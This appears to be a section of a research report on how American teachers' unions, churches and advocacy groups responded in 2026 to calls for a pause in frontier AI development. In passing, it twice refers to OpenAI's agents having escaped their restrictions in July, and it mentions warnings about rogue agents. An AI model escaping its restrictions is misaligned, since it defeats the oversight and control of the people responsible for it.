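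On 27 May she presented a ten-point plan for schools. She proposed no screens for children up to second grade (with exceptions for needs such as disabilities), no use of AI tools by elementary pupils at school, and no companion chatbots for anyone under 16. She also asked for a tax on large technology companies and for research, not funded by the industry, into AI in schools. She said she was not calling for "a ban on AI or a bonfire of Chromebooks". In her view, the companies had kept their promise not to influence the academy's curriculum but had been slow to accept the union's privacy and safety standards because they would have to change their products (Sparks, 2026, *Teachers’ Union’s AI Plan Seeks ‘Big Tech Tax,’ Elementary Screen Bans*).

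The California Federation of Teachers, an AFT affiliate that represents 120,000 teachers, has used the word "pause" for a demand of this kind. It asked Newsom to stop the use of AI in kindergarten through eighth grade for three years, according to EdSource's *California teachers union calls for 3-year pause on AI in K-8 classrooms*. The union cited research linking ChatGPT use to weaker brain connectivity during essay writing, and a study in which students who had used GPT-4 scored 17% lower on a math test. The request is about children's learning, which teachers know well, and would not restrict what any company may develop.

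The AFT's convention in Washington, attended by more than 3,000 delegates, adopted *Preparing for the Age of Artificial Intelligence* on 18 July. The resolution is the fullest statement on AI that AFT delegates have voted for. It adopts most of the May plan and commits the union to fight for workers' right to refuse unnecessary, unsafe or untested AI systems adopted without consultation. It also opposes the unrestricted use of AI in warfare and calls for enforceable limits on data centers' emissions and water use. It does not call for a pause in frontier AI development or a data-center moratorium, and it does not mention systems that humans can't control.

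The resolution also commits the AFT to promoting the academy as a "trusted, educator-led initiative". The delegates' vote on the resolution weakens the complaint that members had no say, though it came a year after the academy opened.

Within two weeks in September, the AFT both cooperated with the AI industry and challenged it. On 9 September Weingarten and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced a safety and privacy standard for AI in schools, which the AFT described as legally enforceable. On 15 September she wrote to the Treasury secretary, asking for an investigation into whether the AI industry's borrowing endangered members' pensions, and spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly, a gathering in Washington. By then OpenAI's agents had escaped their restrictions and Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic. In a column the AFT published on 20 September, she wrote that warnings of rogue AI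 agents extinguishing humanity were "no longer the stuff of science fiction", according to VitalLaw's *AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the priority’*.

The harshest criticism came from the World Socialist Web Site's *AFT President Weingarten's AI "safety standard" is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026). The site belongs to a Trotskyist movement that regards union leaders as allies of employers, so its verdict was predictable, but some of its claims can be checked. It says the agreement bars Microsoft from training models on student and teacher data but excludes general-purpose products such as Copilot and Teams, applies only to school districts that ask for it, and expires after two years. It also says no members voted on the agreement. The site objected that Weingarten had shared a platform with Steve Bannon, whom it calls a fascist, though for campaigners who want support from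 both left and right, the mixed platform was the purpose of the event.

### Weingarten's call for a frontier pause

On 1 December 2026 Weingarten called for "an immediate pause" on developing and deploying frontier AI systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks. In *We Must Keep Humans in Control* (Weingarten, 2026), she said the pause should last until "meaningful, enforceable and independently verified safeguards" are in place. She also wanted to prohibit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own capabilities without human direction.

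The first condition is close to what PauseAI and Sanders want. It is vaguer than the Sanders–Casar bill because it sets no computing threshold, and companies could dispute which of their systems are dangerous enough to count. The ban on self-improvement is stricter in one respect, because she did not say that safeguards would lift it.

She left the AFT's agreements with the companies in place, praised the academy, and wrote that the call did not mean walking away from technology companies willing to accept binding safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic, which together supply $10.5 million of the academy's budget, are two of the companies that would have to stop. The money evidently did not prevent her from asking them to. It may have delayed her or made her word the call more carefully, but nothing on record shows that.

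No union body seems to have voted on the demand for a pause. Weingarten wrote "I am calling" when she proposed it, but "our union" when she described the school standards and the academy. The July resolution doesn't cover a pause, and the next regular convention is due in 2028. The AFT's executive council can adopt positions between conventions, but there is no sign that it had adopted this one by early December. Weingarten has won ten elections and can speak for herself without much risk, but a successor or a hostile caucus could drop the demand without having to overturn a vote.

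Members don't seem to have received any request either. The union president's post argues for a pause but doesn't ask teachers to march, sign anything or raise the subject at a chapter meeting. The two New York chapter leaders made a more direct request in 2025, when their open letter asked teachers who wanted to organize around AI in schools to leave their e-mail addresses. If one in a thousand AFT members marched for a pause, there would be 1,800 marchers, more than three times the highest estimate for the London march in February.

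It is hard to say why Weingarten acted when she did. She cited warnings from people inside the AI companies, of which there had been many since July. The Democrats, whom the AFT supports, had just won Congress, which made a bill more plausible. She also gave a reason closer to members' own interests, repeating the warning that the collapse of an AI bubble could damage their retirement savings. That argument could also work against a pause, because a sudden halt might bring down the share prices she worries about.

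### How other unions responded

No other union appears to have replied publicly in the first days after Weingarten's call. Some unions had already endorsed the October walkout, but no other president of a large American union seems to have issued a similar call. The AFL-CIO does not appear to have commented. Weingarten had deferred to the federation over data centers in May, but she made her December call without waiting for it.

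Sanders asked the Senate for a pause on advanced AI the next day. The Hindustan Times article *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* reports that he quoted scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and executives such as Dario Amodei.

Even the AFT's own affiliates had other priorities. On the day of the call, Melinda Person, president of New York State United Teachers, testified to state lawmakers about AI in schools. She asked for statewide rules and recalled that the union had opposed a plan to bring a humanoid robot teacher into a school district in Salamanca, according to WXXI News' *State lawmakers weigh testimony on use of artificial intelligence in schools* (2026). The hearing was about schools, so she had little reason to discuss frontier models, but her testimony gives an idea of how a state affiliate uses its time on AI. Any effort to bring members to a march would have to compete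 with that work.

The National Education Association, the country's largest teachers' union, has 2.8 million members and doesn't belong to the AFL-CIO. In December 2025 its president, Becky Pringle, said that AI could transform learning if government regulated it responsibly, and criticized Trump's order against state AI laws, according to the NEA (2025). The AFT held a similar position before September.

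Unions outside the United States have mostly asked for the same kinds of protection at work. Education International, the worldwide federation of teachers' unions, welcomed the AFT's academy in *Union-powered National Academy for AI Instruction* (July 2025) as a way to put teachers "in the driver's seat". The federation does not seem to have taken a position on a pause in frontier AI development. Britain's Trades Union Congress published a draft AI bill in April 2024 that would require employers to consult workers before using AI for important decisions about them, and give workers the right to have a person review those decisions. The bill regulates employers, so an AI laboratory would have to follow it when hiring or dismissing staff, but not when training a model.

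## Churches and other faith bodies

Churches do not have to limit their demands to what an employer can grant, and they have joined protests before. In Montgomery they housed and financed the bus boycott, and a 1983 pastoral letter from the American Catholic bishops helped the nuclear freeze campaign. The Catholic Church has 1.4 billion members, more than 90 times as many as the AFL-CIO, and Pope Leo XIV has made AI a priority of his papacy. He has asked governments to slow AI down, but by early December 2026 he did not appear to have called for a halt to frontier development or asked parishes to march.

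A religious leader's statement commits few people besides the leader. A vote by a governing body is better evidence of agreement, but pastors can still ignore it. Faith bodies have issued many statements on AI and held a few votes, but there is little sign that local congregations have acted on frontier AI development.

### What the popes have asked for

In January 2025, under Pope Francis, two Vatican departments published *Antiqua et Nova*, a long note on AI and human intelligence. It describes intelligence as an essential part of how God made people in his image, and asks readers to judge each use of AI by whether it promotes human dignity and the common good. It also calls for responses "at all levels of society" under the principle of subsidiarity, which holds that the smallest body able to handle a problem should handle it. A parish can judge a chatbot in its own school, but not an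 unreleased model in San Francisco. *Antiqua et Nova* takes seriously the fear that AI weapons could threaten humanity's survival, but it does not ask anyone to stop developing AI.

Some Catholics in the technology business hoped the Church would go no further. In 2025 Matthew Sanders, whose company Longbeard builds AI products for the Church, told Religion News Service that a pope who asked for a halt would "basically just be wasting his time", because the United States and China would not stop. A halt would hurt his business, but many people with no such interest make the same argument.

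Pope Leo published his first encyclical, the nearly 43,000-word *Magnifica Humanitas*, on 25 May 2026. Encyclicals are among the highest forms of papal teaching. Leo wanted robust laws, independent oversight and less competition among AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *Pope Leo urges world to ‘slow down’ on AI*. He also called for political involvement "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating".

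When Leo defended "a slower pace in adopting AI", he was writing about how fast people start using it, although the newspaper's reading of the passage as a call to slow the development of AI systems is fair. A government could follow his advice by keeping AI out of schools and hospitals while laboratories carried on training larger models. In the report's terms, the encyclical is a demand for regulation, with a strong preference for going slower.

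Leo also asked Christians not to be "passive spectators". OSV News' *Magnifica Humanitas* lists what he wanted them to do instead, including building community in person, teaching young people to love wisdom, spending time with the poor and lonely, and being "a voice for justice". A parish could reasonably decide that speaking up for justice includes joining a march for a pause, or that it already does everything on the list without marching.

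Pope Leo came closer to the campaigners' concerns after OpenAI's agents broke out in July. On a flight home from France on 28 September, he told reporters that warnings of catastrophe were not "fake news" (OK!, *Pope Leo Says AI Fears Aren't 'Fake News'*, 2026). He was not panicking and felt "relatively optimistic" about safeguards, but *Pope Leo is not ‘in panic mode’ about an A.I. catastrophe* (Dulle, 2026) also quotes him as saying "we can't just sit back". A month later he wrote on X that people must guide and change AI and "when necessary, reject its applications" (NDTV, *Pope Leo XIV Says AI Must Remain A Tool Under Human Supervision*, 2026). His further point, that a reliable system was worth more than an exceptionally powerful one whose consequences nobody could foresee or control, comes close to supporting a pause.

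Leo may have stopped short partly because of a reservation in the encyclical itself. He wrote that on many concrete questions the Church does not claim to have the final word and prefers to encourage honest debate among experts. Whether to halt training above a certain computing threshold is one of those questions. But the reservation didn't keep him from urging countries meeting in Geneva, in the same week in October, to move toward banning lethal autonomous weapons. He had much more doctrine to draw on there, because the Church has been teaching about killing in war for some 1,500 years.

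### The American bishops

The US Catholic bishops have gone beyond statements. On 16 September 2026 the Administrative Committee of their national conference, which acts as its board, unanimously approved a task force on AI, according to Angelus News' *USCCB creates AI task force, citing Pope Leo's urgent warning*. The task force's chairman, Bishop Oscar Cantú of San Jose, in Silicon Valley, said that Pope Leo had "given the Church marching orders" to remind the world that technology is good when it supports human dignity. More than a dozen bishops then went to Capitol Hill to ask for "meaningful safety guardrails" and a law to protect children online.

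When the full conference met in Baltimore in November, Cantú told the other bishops that the task force would help to lobby lawmakers, monitor AI's effects on jobs and advocate for workers. The task force also hopes to collect good practice on young people's use of AI. The bishops also updated their investment guidelines, which other Catholic institutions follow, and the conference will not invest in companies whose AI technologies "fail to safeguard the dignity of the human person", according to AP's *US Catholic bishops new AI task force urges regulation, worker protections*.

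The bishops' investment guidelines are the most concrete decision about AI that any of these religious bodies has made, because they concern money. Someone still has to decide which companies fail the test. Anthropic sold its first public shares the day after Cantú's speech, so Catholic investors soon had a case to consider. The bishops did not ask for a pause or a ban, and their guidelines are for fund managers, not parishioners.

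Cantú said in a video that people who ask what bishops know about technology are "right in saying we don't know much", and added that the bishops were learning quickly.

### Southern Baptists and other evangelicals

The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, decides its positions at an annual meeting of "messengers" from its churches. In 2023 the messengers adopted a resolution calling for "the utmost care and discernment" in developing and using AI. Baptist Standard's *SBC adopts resolution on AI and emerging technologies* describes it as probably the first statement on AI ethics from a major denomination. The resolution asks for moral reflection, but a former head of the convention's ethics commission explained in The Christian Post (2023) that such resolutions are "not binding on the conscience of any Southern Baptist individual or entity",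 though they show where most Southern Baptists stand.

The commission issued a statement of principles in 2019, signed by more than 70 faith leaders, according to Baptist Press (2026). The newest text, Lifeway's *Brentwood Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Christian Ministry* (2026), is about ministers' own use of AI. Pastors, seminary professors and officials from every Southern Baptist agency drafted it in April 2026. They advised ministers to be open about using AI, to keep members' private information out of it, and never to let it replace counseling. They also asked churches to start conversations and teach members to think critically about AI.

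The drafters used "slow down" to urge pastors to think before adopting a tool, not to call for a pause in AI development. They encouraged church members who work on AI to treat the job as a way to love God and their neighbors. This advice would be little help to campaigners who hope researchers will resign on grounds of conscience.

A letter to President Trump in May 2025 was much closer to what the pause groups want. In it, Johnnie Moore, who leads the Congress of Christian Leaders, and Samuel Rodriguez, who leads a large network of Hispanic evangelicals, favored rapid development of AI that could cure diseases but opposed building autonomous, smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control. That position is closer to a superintelligence ban than to a pause. Both men had good access to the Trump White House, which the pause groups lack. But the letter was an appeal from leaders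 to one politician, and no church assembly had voted on it. Moore's organization later signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, whose demands are broader.

Other Protestant bodies took up AI in 2026. The Presbyterian Church (U.S.A.) held a summit in August, and the National Association of Evangelicals issued a policy statement in early October, according to Mint's *AI has a god problem*. Walter Kim, the association's president, said that AI raises "the larger question of what does it mean to be human". Most religious leaders begin with this question, which they are best qualified to answer, but it doesn't lead directly to a view on whether OpenAI should train its next model.

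### Declarations across faiths

The Rome Call for AI Ethics, the best-known interfaith text on AI, began as a Catholic document. The Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's bioethics body, launched it in 2020, with Microsoft and IBM among the first signers. Jewish and Muslim representatives signed in 2023, and leaders of several Asian religions signed in Hiroshima in 2024. Signers endorse principles such as transparency, inclusion and accountability. Large AI companies could sign without changing their plans much, which helps to explain both the document's success and its small effect on the pace of development.

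*Beyond Artificial Intelligence*, a September 2026 opinion piece in ABP Live written from a Hindu perspective, welcomed Leo's encyclical and called for a lasting interfaith alliance in place of "isolated religious statements". The alliance would supply moral guidance, and the piece did not propose that temples or congregations campaign for a halt.

Religious groups that campaign against nuclear weapons have a more practical reason to work together on AI. Letman (2026), in *Faith Leaders Collectively Raise Alarm as AI and Nuclear Weapons Systems Merge*, reports that they are renewing their calls for disarmament as militaries bring AI into nuclear systems. These groups already know how to organize vigils and lobby senators, but their demand is disarmament, and a pause in training commercial models would be a new demand.

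### Who is talking to the clergy

The Future of Life Institute and the Pontifical Academy for Life sponsored a meeting at the Vatican on 30 October 2026, where AI researchers talked with a commission that Pope Leo had set up in May to coordinate the Vatican's work on AI. Stuart Russell told the meeting that developers were trying to build superhuman machines and that they themselves admitted success could well kill everyone on Earth, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. Max Tegmark, the institute's chairman, asked the Vatican for "strong moral leadership".

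Leo received the group 17 days after surgeons removed part of his right lung (Letters from Leo's *Machines Are Tools, Not Persons*). He told the researchers that the ethical principles were already known, and that the "most urgent" task was to identify international institutions that could put them into practice (AP's *Pope says most urgent challenge facing AI race*). Campaigners can use this, since a treaty on frontier AI would need such institutions, but he did not go nearly as far as the institute's demand to prohibit superintelligence.

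It is unclear how the two sponsors divided the cost. The institute can easily afford such a meeting, because it received a very large cryptocurrency gift in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum. The institute also coordinated the Pro-Human AI Declaration, and that spring it spent $8 million on advertising aimed at voters in five states, according to TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*. A lack of money is therefore not the main reason outreach to local congregations has lagged.

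AI companies also want the clergy's attention. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, said at the launch of the encyclical that every frontier laboratory works under incentives that "can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing". According to a New York Times report cited by Mint, Anthropic had lobbied the Vatican unsuccessfully to change its view on whether AI could be conscious. A bishop who invites advice on AI will probably hear from Anthropic as well as from people who want the company to stop developing it.

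PauseAI has also used the encyclical. Its article *Let's disarm AI, says Pope Leo* combined the pope's message with warnings about job losses and described PauseAI's role as helping "citizens and communities" to demand a pause. Such an article may persuade a Catholic who already reads PauseAI's newsletter, but reaching a parish usually takes a parishioner who will ask the priest for ten minutes after Mass.

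### Inside a congregation

Joseph Hutchinson, the 74-year-old pastor of Gospel Light Baptist Church in Orangeburg, South Carolina, recently preached that "AI wants to be God". Members of his congregation had been asking him about AI, and he told a reporter that in about 50 years of preaching he had never heard such anxiety about anything, including wars and the economy. The church has about 150 members, roughly the number of people who marched for a pause in San Francisco in November.

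The organizational explanation suggests that this church is a promising case, because its members are worried and trust their pastor, who has raised the subject with them. But Hutchinson agrees with Trump that slowing down would let China get ahead. He connects AI with the end times foretold in the Book of Revelation and worries about people who are not spiritually ready. His sermon asked members to remember that others could misuse AI's power. One pastor is weak evidence, but his views fit Gary Marx's finding that concern with the afterlife went with less militancy on civil rights. The Southern Baptist drafters reassured ministers that God controls the development of AI and that nothing people create will surprise him, which may also make protest seem less urgent.

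Teaching on human dignity can make a congregation more or less likely to join protests for a pause. It gives members a reason to care about AI that doesn't depend on understanding the technology, and it has led the bishops to defend workers and children. But it also directs attention to harms that people can already see. Archbishop Paul Coakley, president of the bishops' conference, calls AI "a faint reflection of human intelligence". Churchgoers who agree may find it hard to believe that AI could overpower humanity, although a machine doesn't need a soul or humanlike understanding to be dangerous. According to Lifeway, 61% of American Protestant churchgoers are concerned about AI's influence on Christianity and 28% are not. Their concern could be about chatbots that write sermons, so the survey doesn't measure support for a pause.

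Politics has made AI a riskier subject for a priest than it was in May. After the encyclical came out, Doug Burgum, the interior secretary, said he hadn't known that "tech editorializing was part of the role of being pope", according to America Magazine (2026). The investor Peter Thiel said in June that Leo was "working for the Chinese Communists", and in September Trump called the alarm about AI a "hoax". Leo and Trump had already clashed over the Iran war. Most Catholic voters chose Trump in 2024, so a homily in favor of slowing AI down may sound to half the parish like a speech against the president. Some of Leo's admirers have embraced the conflict. *Letters from Leo*, a newsletter, asked its readers to pledge to be "Pope Leo voters" in November and gave them voter guides, which is mobilizing in Hahrie Han's sense but bypasses the parishes.

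AI also competes with older disputes and other concerns for churches' attention. According to Wingfield's *SBC Resolutions Committee wades into hot topics* (2026), the fight over women's roles in the church took priority when the Southern Baptist Convention's committee on resolutions reported on 1 June 2026. The convention's *2026 Proposed Resolutions* (2026) include one giving thanks for the country's 250th anniversary. Catholic bishops have immigration, abortion and the Iran war to consider, and parish priests have practical work such as building repairs.

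Congregations mainly lack a group of members whose job is to keep raising the subject. In 1980 many churches had peace committees that could study the nuclear freeze proposal when it appeared, put it to the congregation and arrange a bus to a protest. The Catholic Church created a Vatican commission and a national task force on AI in 2026, but probably few parishes have anything comparable. The Church could reach a very large number of people through its educational network, which includes more than 1,400 universities and 230,000 schools and other institutions, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Pope's Historic Encyclical*. Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, told Mint that churches are "really good at giving people a vehicle" for advocacy. A parish's existing justice or peace group could probably take up AI faster than a new committee could form.

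No congregation or diocese is among the named partners of the 2026 marches for a pause. Churchgoers have very likely marched as individuals, and reporters could easily have missed a small group from a local church. The organizers don't seem to have expected many churchgoers, since Pull the Plug's sign-up form for its December march apparently offered no bloc for people of faith.

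## Advocacy organizations and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots

Parishes and union locals were not founded to deal with AI, so someone has to persuade them that it concerns them. Human Rights Watch and Greenpeace should be easier to recruit because campaigning is their work, but their staff turn down most of the causes people bring them. Yet in 2012 Human Rights Watch called for a ban on one use of AI before it existed, in weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision.

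### How a few organizations decide what becomes a cause

Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, studied how organizations that protect civilians from war and abuse choose what to work on. In *"Lost" Causes* (2014), she describes a network in which a few organizations she calls gatekeepers, including Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross, have far more connections than the rest. Smaller groups, donors and diplomats look to gatekeepers to judge which problems are serious, so a cause usually spreads once one of them adopts it and stays obscure if they all ignore it.

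Carpenter identified the gatekeepers by tracing links between organizations' websites and surveying people in the field. She also ran focus groups with about 40 senior officials, who discussed how they chose issues and who also judged specific proposals from activists. She then followed three campaigns seeking the gatekeepers' support. One aimed to get armies to compensate civilians harmed in lawful attacks, another to get human rights groups to oppose the circumcision of baby boys, and the third to ban autonomous weapons.

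In *Explaining the Advocacy Agenda* (2014), Carpenter and three colleagues sorted the officials' reasons into five groups: the person proposing the issue, the organization considering it, the political climate, the issue itself, and relations among the organizations in the network. When officials judged a specific proposal, they talked mostly about the issue and about other organizations. They asked whether there were clear victims and a workable remedy, whether the problem fell within their own mandate or another organization's, and whether taking it up would cause trouble for their partners. Officials worried, for example, that opposing infant circumcision would muddle the campaign against female genital cutting.

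An organization can therefore agree that a danger is grave and still decline to work on it. Much of this evidence comes from officials' accounts of their own decisions, and "fit" is easy to find once an organization has already taken up an issue. The autonomous weapons case is stronger because Carpenter began studying it when no leading human rights organization had taken it up.

### From a roboticist's warning to a campaign

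Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, warned about armed robots in a British newspaper in 2007. Two years later he and three other academics founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. They had expertise but few contacts among the gatekeepers, and a weapon that had not yet killed anyone sounded like something from a film.

People who had already campaigned against other weapons took the idea further. Richard Moyes and Thomas Nash, who had worked on the campaign for the 2008 treaty against cluster munitions, ran a small British group called Article 36, which called for a ban on autonomous weapons in early 2012. That October, several organizations agreed to form a coalition. In November, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which argued that fully autonomous weapons could not comply with the laws of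 war and that governments should ban them in advance. The coalition launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London in April 2013.

The campaign's first steering group had nine member organizations, including Human Rights Watch, Article 36, Sharkey's committee, Mines Action Canada, the Dutch peace group now called PAX, the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, and the Nobel Women's Initiative. The campaign now has more than 250 member organizations in over 70 countries.

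Much of the leadership came from the campaign to ban landmines. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, the first coordinator, had worked on landmines for years, as had her colleague Steve Goose. So had Jody Williams, who shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. When they took up killer robots, diplomats and the organizations they wanted as members already knew them.

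They could also tie the issue to existing law. The laws of war already require soldiers to distinguish fighters from civilians and to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, so lawyers could ask whether a machine could do either. The lack of victims was less of an obstacle than it might have been, because governments had banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army used them widely. Human Rights Watch had also campaigned for that ban. A ban was therefore a familiar remedy, and a treaty forum in Geneva was available to discuss it.

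An AI pause has no equivalent law or forum. General-purpose models are commercial products sold mostly for ordinary work, and the laws of war do not restrict how capable a company may make them. A human rights organization that wanted to support a pause would have to work out what kind of violation it was opposing.

### Thirteen years of talks

The campaign's first results came quickly. In May 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's expert on unlawful killings, recommended that countries suspend work on autonomous weapons. That November the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to discuss them, and a formal group of government experts has met since 2017. But the convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. Russia and the United States have resisted a binding treaty.

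Campaigners then turned to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons and three voted against. The United States joined the opponents of a similar resolution the next year. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had asked governments to conclude a treaty by 2026, and the expert group in Geneva was due to report to a review conference that November. The campaign entered 2026 without a treaty, whereas the landmine campaign had won one within about five years of its launch.

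Governments may have had more reason to give up landmines, which were old and cheap, than autonomous weapons, which they expected to need against each other. If so, the comparison is discouraging for a pause, since governments value frontier AI at least as much as autonomous weapons.

### A campaign of organizations

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots has had public opinion on its side. The polling company Ipsos surveyed people in 28 countries around the end of 2020 and found that 61% opposed autonomous weapons. That opposition may be shallow. In 2016 the political scientist Michael Horowitz reported that Americans became more willing to accept these weapons when he told them that the weapons would protect American troops.

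The campaign has not turned this opinion into large protests, and does not seem to have tried very hard. Its efforts have reached people individually. It took a friendly-looking robot to parliaments, collected signatures and staged photographs for the press. The Future of Life Institute helped with an open letter from AI researchers in 2015 and with *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film about swarms of tiny armed drones, which was viewed millions of times online.

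The closest thing to collective action took place at Google, where several thousand employees signed a letter in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google did not renew the contract. The campaign supported the employees, but they already shared a workplace and had organized themselves.

If Human Rights Watch supported a pause, it would probably contribute lawyers and access to diplomats. It depends on donors and has no local branches that could bring people to a protest. Amnesty International does have local groups, so it might be able to.

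### Present harms and extinction

By 2023 most advocacy groups that worked on AI were campaigning about harms people could already see, such as biased hiring software and police use of facial recognition. Some of their allies distrusted the pause campaign from its first week. The 2023 letter cited a paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The four replied within days that the letter focused on hypothetical future minds and neglected what companies were already doing, including exploiting workers and taking people's data. They wanted those practices regulated.

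The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, makes a related argument about corporate power. It holds that the industry's present course would leave the public worse off "whether or not the technology even works well". The case for a pause depends on nearly the opposite worry, that the technology will soon work too well. A group that has told its supporters for years that AI is overhyped would have to explain the change if it then asked them to march against superintelligence. In July 2025 the institute launched a "People's AI Action Plan" with more than 90 labor, consumer, environmental justice and other groups, so groups focused on present harms had a broad coalition before the pause campaign did.

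Organizations that fight technology billionaires also have reason to be wary of a cause that some of those billionaires funded. Wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade on nonprofits and grants meant to make elite institutions take existential risk seriously, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The newspaper also reported that, in research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers concerned about AI safety, the public ranked existential risk lowest among possible worries about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships.

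Critics often say that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025. Headlines about existential risk made readers more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about present harms. The results are good evidence about readers, but weaker evidence about an organization with four people working on technology, who have to put off one report to write another.

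### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The Future of Life Institute tried to produce a text that both sides could sign. In January 2026 it gathered about 90 people at a New Orleans hotel, and participants did not know who else was coming until they arrived, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Progressive activists and MAGA figures met in secret over AI fears*, which relied on The Verge. The organizers excluded AI companies, although executives had attended the institute's 2017 conference on beneficial AI.

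Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published on 4 March, has more than 30 principles on subjects such as monopolies, chatbots that form attachments with children, and companies' legal liability. One principle repeats the conditional ban on superintelligence from the institute's October 2025 statement. Others would ban systems that improve themselves without human control and require independent review before anyone builds some highly autonomous systems. None would halt frontier development as a whole. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn highlighted the ban on legal personhood for AI, labels on AI-generated content and criminal liability for executives.

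Future of Life Institute's *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026) accompanied a list of more than 200 organizations that endorsed the principles that spring. Signers agree only with "the spirit" of the principles, which makes it easy to sign and hard to hold anyone to a particular demand. The list included Public Citizen, Common Cause, the AFT, PauseAI and Georgia Tech's student AI safety group, but also a travel website, a sports photography site and a German network that looks for extraterrestrial intelligence. Several names appeared twice. The length of the list is weak evidence of how many people would act.

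The spring list did not include such large organizations as Amnesty, Human Rights Watch, the American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Greenpeace and the Sierra Club. Amnesty and Human Rights Watch almost certainly knew of the Future of Life Institute, which had campaigned against killer robots alongside them. By September the institute was displaying the logos of three more campaign groups, Ekō, UltraViolet and the Center for Countering Digital Hate.

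The institute's poll of 1,004 likely voters found that 69% favored the conditional ban on superintelligence and 9% opposed it. The sponsor chose the wording, and some questions made one side much more attractive than the other. The result is compatible with Seismic's ranking, because people may readily agree to forbid something they seldom think about. An advocacy group's staff are more likely to hear about the issues their supporters do think about.

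### The Coalition and the Assembly

More than 50 organizations announced a Pro-Human AI Coalition on 15 September 2026, according to Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026). Project Liberty, which the businessman Frank McCourt founded to give people more control over their data, had gone further than most signers of the Declaration. Its institute signed in the spring but noted that the provisions on liability and competition needed more work. Its president, Tomicah Tillemann, then became chief executive of the Coalition, which also has an executive director.

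The Pro-Human AI Coalition has its own staff, but they are not working on a pause. Its five areas of work are policy coordination, cooperation among countries other than the United States and China, economic incentives, the design of safe and open AI systems, and messages "proven to move people from concern to action". Its steering committee consists of the Future of Life Institute, Project Liberty, Ergo Impact, the Omidyar Network (a philanthropic organization), and Mila (a Montreal research institute). The coalition's members include the Atlantic Council and Aspen Digital. These organizations can brief ministers or pay for advertisements, but few have members of their own to bring to a march.

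A Pro-Human Assembly took place in Washington on the same day. Javaid (2026) reported that morning, in *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage to promote curbs*, that Senator Sanders and Bannon would appear there to press Congress to act faster on AI. Barrett (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground* that they agreed unchecked AI was dangerous and Washington was moving too slowly. The World Socialist Web Site reported that Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO was also there, along with Amy Kremer, whose group organized the Trump rally that preceded the January 2021 attack on the Capitol.

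The Assembly attracted people with large followings who otherwise had little in common. Bannon can reach his podcast audience, and Shuler can reach her affiliates. Appearing together did not commit either of them to the pause that Sanders wanted, and in June Shuler had refused to support even a data-center moratorium.

### Who has taken a position on a pause

By early December 2026, few large advocacy organizations had publicly supported or opposed a pause in frontier AI development. The table leaves out groups founded mainly to work on AI risk, except for the Alliance for Secure AI, which changed its position during the autumn.

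| Organization | Signed the Declaration | Closest demand to a frontier pause | What it did beyond signing or issuing a statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Citizen | Yes | A court order to stop five companies developing new models | Joined a lawsuit |
| Heat Initiative | Yes | The same court order | Joined the same lawsuit |
| Alliance for Secure AI | Yes | The same court order | Joined the same lawsuit |
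| Ekō | By September | The Declaration's ban on superintelligence | Asked the public to sign |
| Common Cause | Yes | The Declaration's ban on superintelligence | Nothing found |
| Fight for the Future | Not on the spring list | Strict regulation | Nothing found on frontier AI |
| Electronic Frontier Foundation | Not on the spring list | None found | Nothing found on frontier AI |
| Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International | Not on the spring list | A treaty on autonomous weapons | Years of staff work on that treaty |
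| Greenpeace USA | Not on the spring list | A data-center moratorium | Joined a letter to Congress |

Greenpeace's position is the easiest to explain by Carpenter's account. In December 2025 it joined more than 200 environmental groups in asking Congress for a moratorium on new data centers. Data centers use electricity and water, and local groups were already fighting them. A model escaping human control is not obviously an environmental issue. Amnesty and Human Rights Watch do not seem to have explained why they have no position on a pause, and they may never have formally discussed one.

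The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, has published general principles that weigh against a pause, though they don't address one directly. EFF prefers to start with existing tools such as privacy lawsuits, and thinks any new protection should be "tailored to the actual problem". It also wants to stop today's largest companies from blocking new developers. A pause could undermine that aim by keeping the companies with the best models ahead.

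Fight for the Future, a digital rights group that campaigns against facial recognition, raised the same concern but took the danger more seriously. Its *Schumer’s new AI framework reads like it was written by Sam Altman* (2024) criticized a Senate plan for AI over discrimination and civil rights. By 14 September 2026, the group's director, Evan Greer, was calling unregulated AI "an existential threat to human rights and liberty, if not humanity itself" in *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026). She asked for urgent, strict regulation that would not undermine open-source models or entrench the largest companies, but neither supported nor rejected a pause.

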